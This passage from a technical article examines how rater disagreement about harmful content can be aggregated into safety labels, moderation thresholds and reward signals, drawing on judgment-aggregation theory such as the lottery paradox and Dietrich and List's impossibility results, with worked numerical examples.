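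A developer could also try to make a chatbot's answers vary the way people's do. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that few papers have tried to match a language model's outputs to a distribution of human values. One earlier system it describes uses separate models for different communities and weights them by each community's share of the population. Varying answers this way is useful for representing opinions, but a chatbot shouldn't give a dangerous answer 30% of the time just because 30% of raters called it safe. For a safety classifier, the distribution is an estimate of how people would judge an item.

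An AI judge's own uncertainty contains useful information, but it can't be assumed to match the distribution of human judgments, because the judge may not be unsure about the same items that divide people. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested GPT-4o and three smaller models, all since overtaken by newer ones. Averaging a judge's possible answers, weighted by probability, was more accurate than using its most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. However, when Bazaid and Zubiaga asked GPT-5.6 Terra how many of three annotators would call a comment sexist, its answers were no better than the word-based classifier at identifying contested comments on most of the test sets.

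### Too few raters

With three raters, the share who flag an item can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1. If 30% of the pool would flag an item, there is a 34% chance that none of the three will. Such errors tend to cancel out in training, because the model learns from many similar items. They matter more when someone wants to know how contested a particular item is, or to test the model. Even a correct prediction of 30% will differ from the three raters' share by about 21 percentage points on average.

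One remedy is regularized averaging, which pulls each observed share towards a typical value. Suppose 10% of raters typically flag an item for hate, and the developer gives that figure the weight of two extra raters. If one of three raters flags an item, its share becomes (1 + 0.2)/5, or 24%, instead of 33%. This is linear pooling with the typical distribution added to the raters' judgments, so the result is coherent if the developer takes the typical values for all criteria from one joint distribution and uses the same weight for every criterion.

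More complicated methods may not be worthwhile for yes-or-no labels. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, collected 39 people's answers to 1,020 questions about social attitudes and used some people's answers to predict the distribution of the others'. With yes-or-no answers, a trained prediction model did little better than regularized averaging. The model needed about 44% fewer people to match regularized averaging on a five-point scale, and about 54% fewer on an 11-point scale.

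When there are few votes, how a program uses them may also matter. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained image classifiers with 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image and tested them against the full distribution of human answers. Training on single votes gave better predictions than training on vote shares in all 12 comparisons, although both have the same target. But the differences were small, and with only five repetitions per comparison, none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. With all the available votes, the two methods performed equally well, and both predicted the human distribution much better than training on majority labels did.

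### Mistakes counted as opinions

A distributional target counts a careless click as a minority opinion. In the earlier example with 14 criteria, each rater wrongly flags each criterion 5% of the time. The joint distribution then correctly records that 51% of raters called a harmless reply unsafe, and the model learns to give "unsafe" a 51% probability. Keeping the joint distribution prevents a contradiction but doesn't correct the raters' mistakes.

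Muhumuza and colleagues tried to separate mistakes from real disagreement by using the words that HateXplain's raters had highlighted to justify their labels. They looked at posts that raters agreed were harmful but that some labeled hateful and others offensive. In 58% of the pairs of raters who chose different labels, the words both raters highlighted made up more than half of the words either highlighted. This suggests that many raters noticed the same thing but differed about how serious it was. But Muhumuza and colleagues accept that a two-to-one split could still come from one person misreading the post.

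Repeated questions give a more direct estimate of carelessness. Bazaid and Zubiaga's raters were right on 98.3% of clear test items and repeated their earlier answer 93.4% of the time when shown a comment again. They were evidently paying attention, but they still changed about one answer in 15, so some two-to-one splits might have reversed if they had been asked again. In VariErr, the dataset behind one of the LeWiDi-2025 tasks, four people explained their labels for 500 items and then judged whether each explanation was valid. A project could do the same with its disputed harm labels and remove those that the raters themselves no longer accept.

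Removing whole raters is riskier. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) warns that spam filtering distorts the distribution of labels. For example, a filter that excludes anyone who often disagrees with the majority will remove attentive people with unusual views as well as careless raters. It is better to exclude raters who fail test items with clear answers, because this doesn't penalize disagreement about hard cases.

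### Whose distribution it is

Rater shares describe the people who took part, and a different group might have produced different shares. In Ali and colleagues' study, men rated the same responses 18% less toxic than women did. Even people with similar backgrounds can differ widely. Bazaid and Zubiaga's three Moroccan raters were all born and living in Morocco, but one called 33% of the comments sexist and another 55%. With only three raters, replacing one could noticeably change the target for the whole dataset.

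*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, reports that workers who fear losing pay may give the answer they think the client wants instead of their own. The recorded shares would then show less disagreement than exists. The review also cites evidence that people are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group, so the share who flag an insult can depend on how many members of that group the project recruited.

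A developer can correct for some of this by changing the weights. Suppose two of ten raters belong to the group that a joke is about, and only those two find it hateful. If all ten raters have equal weight, the share of "hateful" judgments is 20%. If the targeted group and everyone else each get half the total weight, it is 50%. Both distributions are coherent, so the mathematics can't determine which is right. The developer has to decide whose judgment the model should predict, and needs enough raters from each group to estimate it, because giving two raters more weight doesn't show what others in their group would think.

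## Turning the distribution back into a decision

A chatbot has to answer or refuse, and a moderation system has to leave a post up or take it down. A model that predicts a distribution of judgments therefore needs another step to turn its probabilities into a yes or a no. If that step compares each probability separately with a cut-off, the contradiction comes back.

### Averaging and then cutting

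As the rounding example showed, majority voting is equivalent to averaging the raters' answers and rounding each average to 0 or 1. In the original three-rater harm table, three propositions each have two supporters.

| | Not hateful | Not dangerous | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raters | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Cut-off of 50% | accept | accept | accept |
| Cut-off of 65% | accept | accept | accept |
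| Cut-off of 70% | undecided | undecided | undecided |

A model that has learned these shares perfectly will reproduce the contradiction. Raising the cut-off changes nothing until it passes two thirds, and then no answer meets it, so no single cut-off gives this reply both a label and reasons consistent with it.

### The lottery paradox

Philosophers met the same difficulty in a puzzle that Henry Kyburg published in 1961. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing. If that is high enough to justify believing that a ticket will lose, you are justified in believing it of every ticket. Together, those beliefs imply that no ticket will win, even though you know that one will.

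Harm categories can produce a version of the lottery paradox. Suppose every rater judges a reply unsafe, each assigns it to exactly one of 14 harm categories, and the categories are equally common. Then 7.1% of raters choose any given category and 92.9% reject it. A system that accepts any judgment shared by at least 90% of raters will label the reply unsafe but reject all 14 categories.

Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, suggest judging such a contradiction by how many beliefs it involves. By the earlier threshold formula, a system that requires more than 90% for each answer can't contradict itself within any ten answers. The contradiction over the 14 categories involves 15 answers. It is less blatant than a contradiction between two answers, but a moderator looking for the reason behind the "unsafe" label still won't find one.

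In *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, Douven and Romeijn make the resemblance to voting exact by treating each voter as a possible state of the world and the share of voters who accept a proposition as its probability. They use this correspondence to extend List and Pettit's impossibility theorem to rules that take all the propositions together instead of one at a time.

Their argument applies to the three raters. Raters B and C support "not hateful", Raters A and C support "not dangerous", and Raters A and B support "unsafe". Swapping two raters turns any of these propositions into another, so they have the same probability and the same logical relations to everything else. A rule that uses only such formal features must accept all three or none. To choose among them, a developer has to consider what the propositions mean, such as how harmful it would be to miss a danger.

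### From degrees of belief to yes or no

Dietrich and List ask whether any rule could turn probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs while meeting four conditions:

1. **Universal domain.** The rule works for every coherent set of probabilities.
2. **Consistency and completeness.** The resulting beliefs never contradict one another, and they settle every question.
3. **Independence.** Whether the rule accepts a proposition depends only on that proposition's probability.
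4. **Certainty preservation.** If every probability is already 0 or 1, the rule leaves the answers as they are.

They prove that no rule can meet all four conditions if the propositions include every combination that "not", "and" and "or" can form from at least two separate questions. The proof uses a theorem about voting. Any such rule would also give us a voting method, since we could compute the share of raters who accept each proposition and apply the rule to those shares. The method would be consistent and complete, decide each proposition separately, and adopt the panel's judgments whenever the raters agreed on everything. For these sets of propositions, the theorem shows that only a dictatorship, which always copies the same rater, meets those requirements. But a method that uses only the shares can't tell which judgments came from that rater, so no such rule exists.

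The agenda with only "hateful", "dangerous", "unsafe" and their negations leaves out combinations such as "both hateful and dangerous". Dietrich and List show that one rule remains possible on agendas of this form. For harm labels, that rule assigns a label whenever its probability is above zero, just as the earlier rule "flag if any rater flags" assigns it on a single vote. A higher cut-off fails for much the same reason as before, because "hateful" and "dangerous" can each fall below it while their combined probability puts "unsafe" above it.

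Dietrich and List call the surviving rule "degenerate". It is useless for a trained classifier because the standard output functions never give a probability of exactly zero, so the system would flag everything. If a project adds the label "severe" for replies that are both hateful and dangerous, no rule is possible for the larger agenda, not even this one.

Letting the rule suspend judgment on some questions doesn't help much. If it must still accept whatever follows from what it has accepted, then on these richer agendas it can accept a proposition only when its probability is 100%. *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (Wang and Kim, 2023) extends this result to panels of three or more members who each report probabilities, as an ensemble of classifiers does. With "unsafe" and "severe" both on the agenda, the group can accept a proposition only when every member of some fixed subgroup is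 certain of it. If all members count equally, that subgroup is the whole panel.

A developer might instead let a reviewer choose among several acceptable sets of answers. Dietrich and List (2019), in *The relation between degrees of belief and binary beliefs*, tested that idea by allowing the same probabilities to fit more than one set of beliefs. The impossibility remained as long as each proposition's own probability determined whether one had to accept it. They conclude that judging propositions one at a time causes the problem, and that relaxing this condition is the only convincing way to avoid it.

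### One distribution, several decisions

The remedies are easier to compare on a distribution without the three-way tie. Suppose a model predicts that 30% of raters would find a reply only hateful, 30% only dangerous, and 40% neither. Then "hateful" and "dangerous" each have a probability of 30%, and "unsafe" has a probability of 60%.

| Decision rule | Hateful | Dangerous | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
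| Cut every probability at 50% | no | no | unsafe |
| Cut the criteria at 50% and apply the linking rule | no | no | safe |
| Decide the verdict alone, with equal costs | open | open | unsafe |
| Take the most probable set of answers | no | no | safe |
| Minimize expected errors | no | no | safe |
| Same, with a wrong "safe" costing three times as much | tied | tied | unsafe |
| Keep the probabilities | 30% | 30% | 60% |

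Only the first row is contradictory. The second is premise-based aggregation applied to a model's predictions, with all its earlier strengths and weaknesses.

**Deciding the verdict by cost.** Let *u* be the probability of "unsafe", *M* the cost of showing an unsafe reply, and *F* the cost of withholding a safe one. Withholding has the lower expected cost when *uM* is greater than (1 − *u*)*F*, or

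*u* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 50% and the system withholds the reply. This is equivalent to conclusion-based aggregation, because the label matches the majority verdict. If one error is worse than the other, the required share of raters changes. Blocking a reply takes only 20% of raters if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, but more than 75% if a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss.

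In the formula, *u* is the chance that the reply really is unsafe, but a model trained on rater shares predicts what share of people would call it unsafe. The two can differ widely when most raters miss a coded insult or share a misunderstanding. If the developer cares about objections themselves, the share is the right value for *u*, and *M* then measures how bad it is to overrule each person who objects.

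**The most probable set of answers.** "Neither" is the most common complete judgment at 40%, so the label is "safe" even though 60% of raters disagree. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (Nguyen, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2020) explains that this choice is best when a set of answers counts as wrong unless every answer is right. In one of its examples, with three labels, the probability of three noes is 1/4 and the probability of three yeses is 3/16. Each label taken alone has a 9/16 probability of applying, so deciding each one separately gives three yeses, even though three noes are more probable.

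For a long harm checklist, the most probable judgment set can be a very poor guide to the verdict. Suppose each rater has an independent 15% chance of flagging each of 14 categories. About 90% of raters will flag at least one category and so call the reply unsafe. But the most common judgment set is still the one with no flags, at 10%, because the raters who object are split among thousands of other sets, each with less than 2%.

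A developer can also assign a loss to each kind of wrong answer and choose the consistent set of answers with the lowest expected total loss. If every error has a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.2 for "safe" and 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.4 for "unsafe because hateful", so the label is "safe". With equal losses, this is the distance-based rule applied to probabilities. The label changes to "unsafe" once the loss for wrongly saying "safe" is more than 4/3 of the loss for any other error. The developer must then give a reason that 70% of raters reject, and hatred and danger are tied as possible reasons.

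These calculations combine the raters' judgments first and decide afterwards. A developer with a separate model for each rater could instead decide within each model and then combine the decisions. Nguyen and colleagues compared these two orders for groups of classifiers and found some evidence that combining first works better when errors on separate labels add up, and that deciding first works better when one wrong label makes the whole set count as wrong.

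**Accepting answers in sequence.** Another proposal for the lottery, which Douven and Romeijn attribute to the philosopher Gilbert Harman, is to update the probabilities after each acceptance. If the system first accepts "not hateful", it drops the 30% who saw only hatred. "Unsafe" then falls from 60% to 30/70, or 43%, and the label is "safe". If the system starts with "unsafe", it accepts that at 60%, and the label is "unsafe". Whoever sets the order therefore decides the disputed cases, as in sequential voting.

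**Deciding only the stable cases.** Dietrich and List describe a method by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb that adjusts the cut-off to each distribution. It requires a proposition that would remain more likely than not whatever compatible information we learned. The method leaves the label open here because neither "unsafe" nor "not hateful" passes this test. The probability of "unsafe" falls to 43% if we rule out hatred, and the probability of "not hateful" falls from 70% to exactly 50% if we learn that the reply is unsafe.

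Now suppose 45% of raters find the reply only hateful, 35% only dangerous and 20% neither. "Unsafe" starts at 80% and stays above 60% whichever criterion is ruled out, so the method accepts it without settling whether the reply is hateful or dangerous. A project could use such a test to label the clear cases automatically and send the others to a person. A moderation system with human reviewers can reasonably leave some items undecided, although Dietrich and List think it would be ad hoc to say that a rational believer can't hold awkward probabilities.

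**Keeping a graded output.** A dashboard that shows 30%, 30% and 60% is consistent and loses less information than any label. It suits audits, research and queues for human review. But a post awaiting review is still either visible or hidden, and the reviewer will eventually have to choose between the two.

### When any category can trigger a flag

In a moderation system that flags an item when any category score passes its threshold, the thresholds act as the quotas in premise-based aggregation. If the scores in the example are accurate and both thresholds are 50%, the system lets through a reply that 60% of raters would call unsafe.

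Lowering both thresholds to 25% flags that reply, but it also flags one that the same 30% of raters find both hateful and dangerous and the other 70% find harmless. The two replies have identical category scores, so no category thresholds can separate them. The system needs either a separate estimate of the overall verdict or the joint distribution, from which it can calculate one.

Category thresholds can guarantee that the system flags every reply a majority calls unsafe, but only if they are low enough to also flag replies that few raters object to. It is enough for the thresholds to total 50% or less, because the category shares add up to at least the share of raters who say "unsafe". With OpenAI's 13 categories and equal thresholds, each would be about 3.8%. The system would then flag a reply that only one rater in 25 finds hateful and nobody finds objectionable in any other way.

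Providers often leave part of this choice to their customers. Google's *Safety settings* lets developers choose a threshold for each category, and any category they don't set defaults to "Off" for Gemini 2.5. Sample code in Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* blocks harassment only at the "high" level but hate speech at "medium" and above. A reply rated "medium" for harassment and "low" for hate speech would pass. Another developer with stricter settings would block the same reply, so the two products would in effect use different quotas.

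### When training needs a single reward

Reinforcement learning usually reduces the assessment of a reply to one number. This rules out contradictions in the output, but choosing the formula for that number also means choosing how to combine the judgments.

Suppose a useful answer earns 1 point more than a refusal, and the developer subtracts the answer's harm score multiplied by a weight of 2. A refusal has no penalty. If the harm score is the probability of "unsafe", which follows the verdict, the penalty is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and refusing earns more. If it is the highest category probability, which follows the criteria, the penalty is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and answering earns more. With the first score, a weight of 2 makes refusal better once more than 50% of raters object. Raising the weight to 4 lowers that threshold to 25%.

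Training can then turn a divided judgment into nearly uniform behavior. Many methods limit how far the model moves from its starting point by penalizing the change. At the best balance between reward and penalty, the odds of answering are the original odds multiplied by *e* raised to the power Δ/*β*, where Δ is the reward for answering minus the reward for refusing and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the raters split 60 to 40, the model originally answered half the time, and *β* is 0.05. Under the first formula, Δ is −0.2 and the model ends up answering about 2% of the time. Under the second, Δ is 0.4 and it answers more than 99.9% of the time.

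The choice can also enter through a reward model's training data. For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues trained one model on rankings of helpfulness and another on rankings of harmlessness. In the harmlessness rankings, they required every response labeled safe to rank above every response labeled unsafe. A ranker who thought a label was wrong could report it, and the research team then reviewed the comparison. Otherwise, the labeling procedure also determined the order of any safe and unsafe response. If a vote on the criteria cleared a response that most raters had called unsafe, the harmlessness model would learn to score it above every response labeled unsafe.

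### Who makes the postponed choice

A labelling team that keeps the full distribution leaves the choice of aggregation procedure to someone later in the process, who may have less information and may not realize they are making a choice. An engineer who gives a classifier one output per category rules out using the share of raters who said "unsafe". The person who sets the weight of a safety penalty is setting a quota, perhaps while trying to reduce complaints about refusals.

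An application's developer often makes the final decision. OpenAI's moderation model returns a score for each category, but the only output listed for the item as a whole is a flag, not a probability. A developer who sees scores of 30% in two categories therefore can't tell whether 30% or 60% of raters would object to the item. OpenAI suggests using the overall flag for a first decision and the category results for purposes such as routing and human review. When a developer requests moderation scores along with a generated reply, the language model still writes the reply, and OpenAI tells the developer to check the scores before showing it.

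The people who train the model can prevent this by having it output the predicted share of "unsafe" verdicts separately. They can also state how serious they assumed each type of error to be, or which quotas they assumed, when they set the default thresholds. An auditor should then repeat the earlier count on the system's final decisions as well as on its training labels. For items with complete judgment sets, the auditor should compare the system's decision to the raters' majority verdict and to the result of voting on each criterion. The final decisions need checking because a later change to one threshold can switch the system from one to the other without changing any labels in the dataset.
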